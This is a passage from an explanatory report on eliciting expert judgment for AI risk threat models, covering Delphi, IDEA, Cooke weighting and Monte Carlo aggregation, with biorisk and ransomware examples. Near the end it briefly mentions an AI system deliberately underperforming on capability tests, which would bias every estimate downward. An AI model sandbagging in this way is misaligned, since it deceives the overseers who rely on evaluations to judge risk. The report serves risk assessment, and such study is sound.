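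A supplied baseline is also awkward for an expert who disagrees with it. Suppose the supplied baseline is 25%, but an expert thinks the true baseline is 10% and that the LLM would double it. They could answer 20%, which is what they believe but looks as if the LLM hinders the attackers. They could also double the supplied figure and answer 50%, or add the ten points they expect from the LLM and answer 35%. All three answers express the same opinion, and a single number doesn't show which method the expert used.

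In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues limited this risk by including past data only where it was public and needed to clarify the question. A threat pathway is harder to describe without a baseline, because most panellists have never seen an attack from the attacker's side.

Some people misread the question, and Murray and colleagues found that interpretations differed most on the early puzzles. Besides the two people whose answers they dropped, one expert gave 75% for the easiest puzzle and lowered it to 30% after the discussion. The supplied baseline implied a 75% chance of failure, so that expert may have estimated failure instead of success.

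### Three planted errors

Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. The reviewer knew that the model might contain false values, which makes the test easier than ordinary reviewing.

The changes to the best guesses were large, from 50% to 85%, from 70% to 90%, and from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected only mildly to the first two. They called the first set of numbers "probably a little high" and suggested 60% instead of 85%, which is closer to the original 50% but may also show some anchoring on the false number. On the second, they said only that the estimates felt a little high too. Murray and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer's view was closer to 70% than to 90%, but someone who would have said 85% might have used the same words. The objection to the third was clearer, since the reviewer didn't expect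 that step to be a significant obstacle.

A reviewer who spots only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. A reviewer who objects to every number would also catch all three. The published record covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer also objected to some of the nine genuine numbers.

The test also doesn't show whether the original numbers were right. It suggests that one cybersecurity specialist, who was on the alert for mistakes, shared the modelers' rough sense of what was plausible. The test was still worth running, because it would have been a serious warning if the reviewer had missed all three changes.

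### Questions that are risky to ask

A clear question describes the attacker, the resources, the step and the goal. For some subjects, that description is an information hazard because it could help someone do harm. The experts' explanations can be more hazardous, because the best way to justify calling a step easy may be to describe how to do it.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main event, where participants discussed their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They asked these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, in which participants gave only numbers, as *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains. Questions about smaller disasters, such as a pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population, stayed in the main event.

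This seems a reasonable precaution, but it left a large disagreement unexplained. The biorisk experts' final median for the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. This hundredfold difference was the widest in the biorisk results. The superforecasters' median had fallen about tenfold since the first survey, while the experts' had risen slightly. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so their median could easily have been different. Even so, written reasons might have shown whether the two groups disagreed about biology, people's motives or how hard it is to kill everyone.

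Organisers can also protect details by wording a question coarsely. The tournament asked how many times non-state groups would kill at least 100,000 people with biological weapons, but not how they would do it. Coarse wording brings back the original problem, because each panellist has to fill in the scenario. This may have affected the tournament's results. The experts saw more danger overall than the superforecasters, yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The organisers suggest that the experts may have been thinking of other routes that no question covered, or that one or both groups weren't connecting their overall estimates to their specific ones.

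Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a judgment. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that a recent speed-up in its models' progress came from human research, not AI assistance. It says its most direct evidence is interviews with the people involved, but that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. An organiser with a sensitive threat pathway can do the same, but everyone else then has to trust the reviewers, who may not be free to say what persuaded them.

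## Running the panel: Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Experts give different answers even to a well-written question. Some know things the others don't, and some have misread the question, so it would help them to compare notes. But people who compare notes also copy each other. Delphi and the IDEA protocol both try to help experts learn from each other with less copying.

### Delphi, round by round

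Suppose an organiser asks seven bicycle mechanics what share of beginners fit a new chain correctly on their first attempt. In the first round, the mechanics answer separately in writing and give their reasons. Their answers are 20%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%.

The organiser then sends everyone a summary without names. It might give the median (40%) and the range covering the middle half of the answers (30% to 60%). A good summary also includes the panellists' reasons for their answers. The mechanic who said 90% might learn that the others were picturing a beginner without an instructional video.

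In the second round, the mechanics answer again and can keep or change their numbers. Their new answers are 30%, 35%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 60%. The organiser can then send out a new summary and hold a third round, and more after that. The mechanics never talk to each other, because everything passes through the organiser.

It is less clear when to stop. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for health economists, reports that Delphi studies have no established definition of consensus and that organisers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. If a mechanic "agrees" by being within ten points of the median, four of the seven (57%) agree in the first round and six (86%) in the second. With a 51% threshold, the organiser could have declared a consensus before any of the mechanics had seen the others' answers.

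Some organisers end the rounds when the answers stop changing, and others fix the number of rounds in advance. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi fixes the number, and the organiser then combines the answers mathematically. Soares and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which three melanoma experts answered twice and the researchers averaged their final answers. A fixed number seems safer for a threat pathway, because an organiser who carries on until the experts agree will probably get agreement in the end, if only because they want to finish.

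### What IDEA changes

IDEA also has two rounds of private answers, but with an open discussion between them.

1. **Investigate.** The experts read the question, look for evidence and answer privately, normally in the four-part format.
2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows them everyone's answers without names. They discuss the reasons in a meeting or by email, with a facilitator's help.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
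4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the final answers mathematically, either as a plain average or with more weight for experts who did well on test questions.

The IDEA discussion lets experts question each other immediately. Another mechanic can ask the one who said 90% whether the beginner has a video, and the facilitator can settle the matter for everyone. In a Delphi study, the mechanic who said 90% can give a reason, but nobody can ask about it until the next round.

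IDEA also differs from many Delphi studies in not seeking consensus. A mechanic who still believes 90% after the discussion can give that answer again, and it will count toward the average. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to predict whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, explains that nobody has to agree to a group judgment because the answers are combined mathematically.

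The Sheffield elicitation framework, known as SHELF, aims for agreement. Each expert first gives a private probability distribution, which describes how likely they consider each possible value. The experts then meet with a facilitator and try to settle on one distribution for the group. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion. Soares and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used the method to estimate how long patients with a blood cancer would survive after a new therapy, because the trial had not run long enough to show it. A single distribution is convenient as a model input. But since the experts give no second private answer, nobody can tell whether they changed their minds or just gave in. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, found only one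 study testing the method's accuracy. In that study, the group's distribution was better than each individual's first attempt, but the group had only three members.

### Whether the extra rounds help

The best-known review of Delphi experiments is *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright. They found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures.

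These counts are encouraging, but they don't measure how much better Delphi was. Rowe and Wright also warn that the laboratory versions differed a lot from the original idea, for instance in how much the participants knew and the feedback they received. In a 2001 guide, they recommend including everyone's reasons in the feedback and say that three rounds are generally enough.

The test of IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef is closer to real use, because many of the participants worked on the reef and the organisers could later compare their answers with measurements. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round. The organisers divided them at random into eight groups of nine or ten. They had two weeks to answer questions on topics such as sea temperature, coral bleaching and the number of starfish. Participants then saw a graph of their own group's answers and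 spent ten days discussing the answers by email. The second round was completed by 58 people.

The table covers the 13 of 14 questions that the organisers could score. The error score is based on the ratio between the estimate and the true value, after the organisers put all the questions on a common scale. A perfect score is zero. The last two rows are for 80% ranges, so the ideal there is 80%.

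| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error of all 58 people averaged together | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Median group's ranges that contain the true value | 69% | 77% |
| Ranges of all 58 averaged together that contain the true value | 69% | 69% |

The second round reduced the typical group's error by about 13%, and the group's ranges captured roughly one more of the 13 true values. But averaging the first-round answers had already made the typical group about 25% more accurate than the typical individual, so an organiser who can run only one round gets most of the benefit, as long as several people answer.

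The evidence of improvement is stronger for individuals than for groups. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups improved and two got worse. If a second round were equally likely to help or hurt, at least six would improve about 14% of the time. When a group's best guess changed, it got closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

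Groups improved overall even though barely more than half of their changes were improvements, possibly because a few changes were very large. On the starfish question, two people each moved their estimates more than 20 starfish per survey closer to the true figure, which was below one. Hemming and colleagues say that improvements of this size usually came from clarifying the wording. The discussion may therefore have been most useful for catching misunderstandings, which is still a good reason to have one.

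The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement could have come just from thinking again. Simply asking people to answer again would also take less effort to run. Participants did say the graphs helped them see where they had misread a question.

IDEA has some support from other fields too. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has been used in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity, and that people using it accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. But Hanea and colleagues know of no large, well-designed experiment that compares IDEA, SHELF and the other main protocols with each other, so the case for choosing IDEA over Delphi rests partly on common sense.

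### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The seven mechanics agreed much more in their second round, when the middle half of their answers covered 15 percentage points instead of 30. But if the true share of beginners who fit the chain correctly is 70%, the panel also became less accurate, because its average answer fell from 46% to 42%. The mechanic who first said 90% had been closer to 70% than most of the others, but moved to 60% to fit in.

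One theory of why Delphi works is that people who know little about the subject change their answers a lot, while people who know it well change theirs little, so the group moves towards the better-informed answers. If so, convergence is a good sign. But in their reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no correlation between how accurate people were in the first round and how much they changed their estimates.

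Dropouts can also make a panel look more united. If two people put a step at 5% and six put it at 40%, and the two lose patience and leave, the next summary will show agreement at 40% even though nobody has changed their mind. This doesn't seem to have happened in the reef study, where the 18 people who left had done about as well in the first round as those who stayed, and most of them said they were too busy.

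A committee of the US National Academies objected to a risk assessment that treated agreement among its experts as reassuring. The assessment covered 13 pathogens and used what its organisers called a modified Delphi method, with three rounds of voting. Its report concluded that the experts' opinions had converged and differed in reasonable ways from the limited data on humans and animals. The committee found no scientific support for this conclusion. Repeated voting can't show whether the experts or the data are wrong when they disagree.

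If experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons, they probably have different evidence or assumptions. Forcing them to agree would hide that difference from whoever uses the estimate.

### The 2015 bioweapons panel

In 2015, a risk analysis was due to examine whether certain biological research could help someone make a weapon. Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015) that this required knowing how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security. They used a Delphi study to estimate that likelihood.

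*Risk* (2015), an Ars Technica news report, describes the panel. The 59 participants were involved in setting policy on bioweapons and included current and former US officials, academics and people from industry. Their backgrounds ranged from biology and medicine to national security and international affairs. They answered anonymously, reviewed each other's answers, and could then change their own.

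For one question, respondents estimated the probability of a large-scale biological attack, affecting at least 100 people, within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%.

The panelists disagreed almost as much as they could have, with answers ranging from 1%, from someone who thinks such attacks should hardly worry a government, to 100%, from someone certain that one is coming. The average is a poor summary, because a reader who sees only "57.5%" might imagine 59 people who all thought the chances were slightly better than even.

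Participants still disagreed after reviewing each other's answers, and the question's wording may be part of the reason. Both a hundred mild illnesses and a million deaths would count, so two participants could give very different answers because they had different attacks in mind. The question also covered the whole threat pathway. A participant who said 1% may have thought that few groups wanted to use such weapons, or that many wanted to but would fail. Separate questions about each step might have shown which of these the participant believed.

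Estimates also varied with the participants' backgrounds. Those who had trained in biology thought an attack less likely than the others did, and baby boomers thought it more likely than younger participants did. The first result could mean that biologists know how hard the work is, or that they are reluctant to think badly of their own field. It is harder to see why a person's age should be evidence about the threat. Older participants may have remembered the Cold War weapons programmes, but a panel with a different mix of ages would have given a different average for no good reason.

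Participants agreed more on who might attack. They generally thought that a covert attack, by a state or another group, was more likely than an open attack by a state, and that religious extremists were the most likely attackers. People can apparently agree on how to rank threats without agreeing on how large any of them is.

The ten years ended in 2025 without any publicly known attack of that size. Anyone who answered 100% was therefore wrong, unless a covert attack went unnoticed. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The panel's average of 57.5% scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always gets. But this is a single outcome, and events forecast at 57.5% should fail to happen 42.5% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence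 that the panel was too worried.

*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, a later study by the same researchers, used a modified Delphi to ask biosecurity and biodefence experts what principles and safeguards should apply to laboratory research done for defence. It left open where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable work, which measurement can't settle because it is largely a question about values.

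### Nine cybersecurity experts

SaferAI's panel suits a step-by-step threat model better. In 2025, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's data and demand payment. The threat model contains ten quantities, some probabilities and others counts or amounts. For each quantity, the experts considered five levels of AI capability, defined by benchmark tasks as in the malware pilot.

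Each expert therefore made about 50 estimates, each with four numbers and a written reason, for around 200 numbers in total. The experts worked through them in their own time, then met online to discuss each other's estimates, with superforecasters as facilitators. Afterwards, they went through the estimates a second time.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 50% of the time without AI, an expert can at most double that figure, but could expect ten or a hundred times as many attackers.

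Disagreement about a count still matters, whatever its cause, because the model multiplies its quantities. If two experts agree on everything except the number of criminal groups, and one says 20 while the other says 200, their estimates of total harm will differ tenfold. An organiser who has narrowed the disagreement over each technical step may find that most of the uncertainty came from the counts. Cybersecurity experts may also be the wrong people to ask about the number of attackers, which is more a question for a criminologist or perhaps an economist.

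Disagreement about the counts and amounts also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that the experts were unsure what it would mean in the real world if an AI system solved very hard benchmark tasks. In the summary of their report, they describe disagreement as growing across the estimates generally, but the detailed results show this only for counts and amounts, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

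In the malware pilot, by contrast, the two groups' estimates of a probability moved far apart as the LLM became more capable. The pilot's groups were tiny and held separate discussions, which may have led each to its own view. The nine experts all met in one workshop, which would tend to prevent that.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's range and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so the tendency to give wider ranges when far from the group was much stronger in some experts than in others.

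A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault. If Philip Moriarty had been on a panel of theorists who had only simulated the building of diamond structures, his estimate would probably have been far from theirs, and he would have had good reason to be confident in it. Panellists score well on the measure by deferring to the group, which, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, is sensible only if everyone has roughly the same information. An organiser who recruits bench scientists for their unusual experience hopes that panellists will have different information.

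Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One estimated that a quantity would be a third of its baseline, implying that AI would make attackers worse off, and may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. That expert may have been careless after dozens of estimates, or may have believed that the quantity had nothing to do with solving benchmark tasks. The expert's written reason is the best way to tell, so organisers should insist on reasons even though they take longer to write than the numbers.

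Nobody yet knows whether the second round made these estimates more accurate. They concern attackers with a hypothetical AI system, so unlike the estimates about the reef, they have no measured answers to be checked against.

### Tired experts

According to Murray and colleagues, two rounds of this kind take weeks or months of experts' spare time. Hanea and colleagues repeat earlier advice that 20 questions is a reasonable day's work. At that rate, one round of 50 estimates would take two and a half days, and two rounds a working week. Hanea and colleagues add that other organisers have asked far more, and that no study they know of has measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers.

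SaferAI's rule of skipping probabilities that are already high saves some of this work, and organisers can save more by keeping the panel small. Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve people are usually enough for a fairly stable average, and in the reef study, averaging all 58 people was no better than averaging one typical group. But a panel of any size will be wrong if its members all share the same mistake.

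Running a panel by email is cheaper than flying people to a meeting. The reef study needed only a conference call, some emails and a form, and took five weeks. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could be faster if there were money for it. Few studies have compared the two formats, so organisers mostly choose by budget.

The usual remedy for dropouts is to recruit more people than the panel needs. About a quarter of the reef participants left between rounds, and Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 12 per group. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a Delphi study of biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, asked participants to refer others, partly because Delphi studies lose so many people. Referrals fill the panel but have the usual drawbacks of snowball sampling.

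### Senior people

In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person often speaks first and the others adjust what they say. A junior scientist who does the procedure every week may keep quiet when a professor who last did it twenty years ago calls it easy.

The main protection is that participants first answer in private, so the junior scientist has written down a number and a reason before the professor speaks. Hanea and colleagues say that all the main protocols require private first answers. The reef participants also used code names, and the facilitator passed their comments on by email, so a comment from a professor looked the same as one from a student. Anonymity is harder to arrange in a live meeting, or in a field so small that people recognise each other's opinions.

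The reef results suggest that a panel loses little by ignoring rank. People with the title of doctor or professor did no better than people without it, and neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the true value fell within men's 80% ranges only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women, who gave somewhat wider ranges. A panel that deferred to the people with the best reputations would have deferred mostly to men, who were more overconfident.

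People can also stick too closely to their first answers. The reef participants changed a median of three best guesses out of 13, and Hemming and colleagues saw little sign that they were conforming to the group. Sticking with first answers protects a panel against a dominant member, but it also means that good arguments change fewer answers than they should. To encourage people to reconsider, organisers can ask them for evidence against their first estimate.

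### The facilitator

An organiser who limits the influence of senior panellists may give the same influence to the facilitator, who decides which comments to follow up, when to move on and how to word a clarification. For example, a facilitator who says "Some of you seem rather high" will probably lower the average estimate.

On the starfish question, the reef facilitator asked to hear from people at both the low and high ends. This is a good habit because it brings out the reasons for unusual answers without suggesting which are right. Hanea and colleagues advise choosing a facilitator who has no stake in the decision, and mention training courses for facilitators. A fixed script also limits what a facilitator can improvise. Soares and colleagues describe an IDEA study of a childhood lung infection that used a script for its online workshops.

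The superforecasters SaferAI chose as facilitators are used to turning vague opinions into probabilities, and can help an expert who isn't. But superforecasters have given much lower estimates than specialists on some questions about catastrophe, and a facilitator with a firm view may find it hard to keep that view out of the conversation.

All these remedies are plausible, but Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much a facilitator affects a panel's answers. The reef study couldn't measure this effect, even with eight groups, because one person facilitated all of them.

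## Combining answers within and across steps

After the last round, the organiser has each expert's answer for each step and wants one estimate for the whole threat pathway. This means averaging across experts and multiplying across steps. The choice of average can change the result more than twofold, and so can the order of the two operations.

### Three ways to average

Suppose five experts put the chance of success at one step at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 20%. A less familiar average is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The organiser multiplies the five experts' odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

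combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

combined probability = combined odds / (1 + combined odds).

The table shows what happens to each average when one expert gives a very different answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, but with 90% instead of 30% | 32% | 20% | 30% |
| The same, but with 0.1% instead of 10% | 18% | 20% | 8% |

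The high outlier moves the mean and the geometric mean about equally. The low outlier hardly affects the mean but more than halves the geometric mean, because odds of one in a thousand are about a hundred times smaller than odds of one in nine. If one expert answered 0%, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other four answers.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would cause a different problem, because the combined chances of success and failure might not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 0.1. If two experts put the chance of success at 1% and 99%, they put the chance of failure at 99% and 1%, so the geometric mean is about 10% for both success and failure. Taking the geometric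 mean of the odds instead gives 50% for both.

The best average to use depends on why an outlier differs from the other answers. The median limits the influence of someone who misread the question, such as the expert in the malware pilot who seems to have entered the chance of failure instead of success. But it equally limits the influence of the only panellist who has tried the step and knows that it nearly always fails. The experts' written reasons can help an organiser tell these cases apart, which is impossible from the numbers alone.

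Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a percentage is 5 to 25 and another's is 40 to 60. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 22.5 to 42.5, but both experts think the true value probably lies outside that range. Averaging their probabilities for each possible value instead gives a range of about 6 to 60, which reflects their disagreement. Colson and Cooke report a test of averaging the ends on 33 expert panels. In 18 of them, the averaged ranges matched the true values so poorly that well-calibrated ranges would do as badly by chance less than 5% of the time.

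### Cooke's classical model

These averages weight every expert equally, but Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) traces the method to work that Roger Cooke published in 1988 and 1991. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, 50% of being below the middle one, and 95% of being below the highest. The three values create four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of them for 20 seed questions.

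The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones. The organiser first calculates

D = 2M × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where M is the number of seed questions, s is the actual share of true answers in a bin, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four bins. The score is then the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck. With ten seed questions, an expert whose bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers scores 0.83, the highest possible score for that number of questions. If the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, then six of ten answers fell outside ranges that should have held nine out of ten, and the score is about 0.002.

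Small differences in this score don't mean much. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same outer limits for ten questions, but one got four middle values exactly right. The expert with the exact values scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the bin below the middle value.

Experts get a higher information score the more they narrow down the possibilities. The score compares an expert's answers with those of someone who considers every value in the plausible range equally likely. For a percentage, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the more concentrated answers 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2.

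An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The organiser tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

An expert's weight usually depends mostly on calibration, so confident answers can't make up for being wrong too often. Suppose the expert who scored 0.83 on calibration has an information score of 0.55, and the one who scored 0.002 has an information score of 1.2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives about 0.46 and 0.002, so the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight.

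Most experts score poorly on calibration under this method. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for poor calibration. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports a similar result for newer studies, in which less than a third of experts were statistically accurate. But an expert with zero weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the plausible range. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert would have cut the panel's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

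### Whether the weights improve the answer

Early evidence strongly favoured Cooke's weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that they beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. It also points out that this comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them and scored the results with the formula behind the weights, which would tend to favour Cooke's method.

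Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 later studies. They set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

That result is for calibration multiplied by information. On calibration alone, Cooke's weights did worse than equal weights on the unseen questions, scoring about 75% as high. Their combined score was higher because their information score was twice as high. Cooke's weights therefore produced much more precise but somewhat less reliable answers, which may suit an engineer who needs a usable range but is less suitable when the main danger is overconfidence about a catastrophe.

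Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by others had mixed results. Colson and Cooke review one analysis in which Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. They also review two analyses by another team, only one of which found a significant advantage. They argue that the tests were biased against Cooke's weights because the tests left out one question at a time. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to predict the answer to that question. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't show how big the bias was.

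Hanea and Nane say that equal weights often do well when the organiser only wants a best estimate, and that unequal weights are better for describing uncertainty. A small panel that mainly needs a central number for each step may therefore gain little from working out unequal weights.

### Why good seeds are scarce

A calibration score from ten questions is a rough measure. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, more than any expert would agree to make. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested, and the 33 panels in Colson and Cooke's test had between 7 and 17.

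Even 15 questions may carry less information than their number suggests if they are related. If experts estimate last summer's rainfall in ten neighbouring towns, one unexpected drought can make all ten answers wrong, so a single mistake counts as ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined this problem in three social-science studies, including one on political violence and one on terrorism and conflict. The studies had 18 to 21 seed questions each, but by the paper's main estimates, these carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

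Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, any number of them is worth at most about 15 unrelated questions.

The seed questions may also test the wrong knowledge. Hanea and Nane think the best ones ask for predictions in the same field as the real questions, with answers that arrive soon after the panel finishes. They treat past data from a neighbouring field as a last resort. For instance, when a parasite appeared in a new species of oyster, researchers had no data on that pairing and had to ask about other parasites and oysters. Hanea and Nane say nobody yet knows how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how quantities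 are related.

All of this is harder for rare harms, because the lack of data that leads organisers to consult experts also leaves them without seed questions. Organisers can find past success rates for ordinary laboratory work or some kinds of cyberattack, but there are few measurements of how much AI changes these rates, and those measurements soon go out of date. Small probabilities are especially hard to test. Suppose one expert says a kind of attempt succeeds 1% of the time and another says 0.1%. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 37% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is, so seeing no successes would be unsurprising in either case.

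Scoring well on laboratory questions also doesn't justify giving an expert extra weight on questions about attackers' motives. SaferAI weights all its experts equally, which seems sensible until someone develops a decent set of seed questions for AI risk.

### Multiplying each expert's own answers

Suppose the organiser has chosen the median for each step and now wants the chance that both of two steps succeed. Three experts give these answers:

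| | Step one | Step two, if step one succeeds | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But two of the three experts put the chance at 0.09, so the median of the experts' own products is also 0.09. The organiser's answer is nearly three times as high as the typical expert's, although the arithmetic is correct.

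Experts can give answers like these when they picture different routes, as with the large publisher and the small press in the earlier example. Expert A's route is easy to start and hard to finish, and Expert C's is the reverse. Multiplying the medians gives an estimate for a route that only Expert B has in mind.

Multiplying the means can also give too low a figure. If A had said 0.9 for both steps and C had said 0.1 for both, the mean for each step would still be 0.5, and multiplying the means would still give 0.25. But the experts' own products would be 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.36.

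SaferAI avoids this problem by taking all the numbers for a calculation from one expert and repeating the calculation for each expert. Murray and colleagues do this because an expert's answers to different questions are correlated. If a computer instead picked an expert at random for each step in the table above, one calculation in nine would combine A's 0.9 for step one with C's 0.9 for step two. The result, 0.81, is far higher than any of the three experts believes.

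The method works only if the same people answer every question. Murray and colleagues keep one group for a whole model, partly because estimating some of its quantities helps people estimate the others. This suits a cyberattack, where one specialist may know something about most of the steps. It is awkward when one step needs a virologist and the next needs a criminologist, because neither knows enough about both steps to make multiplying their own estimates worthwhile.

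An organiser could ask both specialists about both steps, which keeps each person's answers consistent, but half the answers would be guesses. The organiser could instead use a separate panel for each subject, as Hanea and Nane suggest for studies that cover several disciplines and as the NRC did for its reactor study. The organiser then has to combine answers from people who may have pictured different routes. Separate panels seem better when the steps need very different skills, because a detailed description of the scenario can get specialists to picture the same route but can't give a virologist expertise in criminology.

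### Monte Carlo simulation and shared causes

Experts who give ranges instead of single numbers make the multiplication harder, since there is no simple way to multiply "probably 20, but perhaps 10 or 90" by "between 5% and 30%". Monte Carlo simulation, the last step of SaferAI's method, gets round this. In detail, it goes as follows:

1. The computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
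2. For each quantity in the model, it draws a value from a curve fitted to that expert's range, so that values the expert considers likely come up more often.
3. It combines the values into a total for the year.
4. It repeats this many times and sorts the totals.

The middle total is the median, and the central 90% of the totals form a 90% range. Because step 1 gives each expert an equal chance of being selected, the totals reflect disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. More repetitions make the results steadier but can't correct a bad estimate.

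For counts and amounts of money, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the most likely number of criminal groups is 20, but it could be as low as 10 or as high as 90, the average is (10 + 4 × 20 + 90)/6 = 30. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would use 20, which would underestimate the average harm by a third from this quantity alone. Even the simulation probably underestimates the total when a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues say this is because the experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks.

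A simulation can also account for shared causes. For the film crews in the earlier example, the computer would first randomly choose whether a crew is well or badly run, then use that kind of crew's chance of success for all three stages.

Someone still has to notice the shared cause and include it in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be hard, with a 10% success rate and 10 attackers, or easy, with a 30% success rate and 30 attackers. If each attacker tries once, there are on average 1 success when the attack is hard and 9 when it is easy, so the overall average is 5. Multiplying the average success rate by the average number of attackers ignores this link and gives 20% × 20 = 4.

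They also point out a shared source of error that could matter more than anything else in the models. If tests understate what AI systems can do, perhaps because the testers didn't try hard enough or a system deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

### Asking for the total as well

In a survey on bioterrorism, Righetti asked people to estimate the total as well as the parts. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the six-parameter model in March and April 2025, spending about five hours each. Righetti paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

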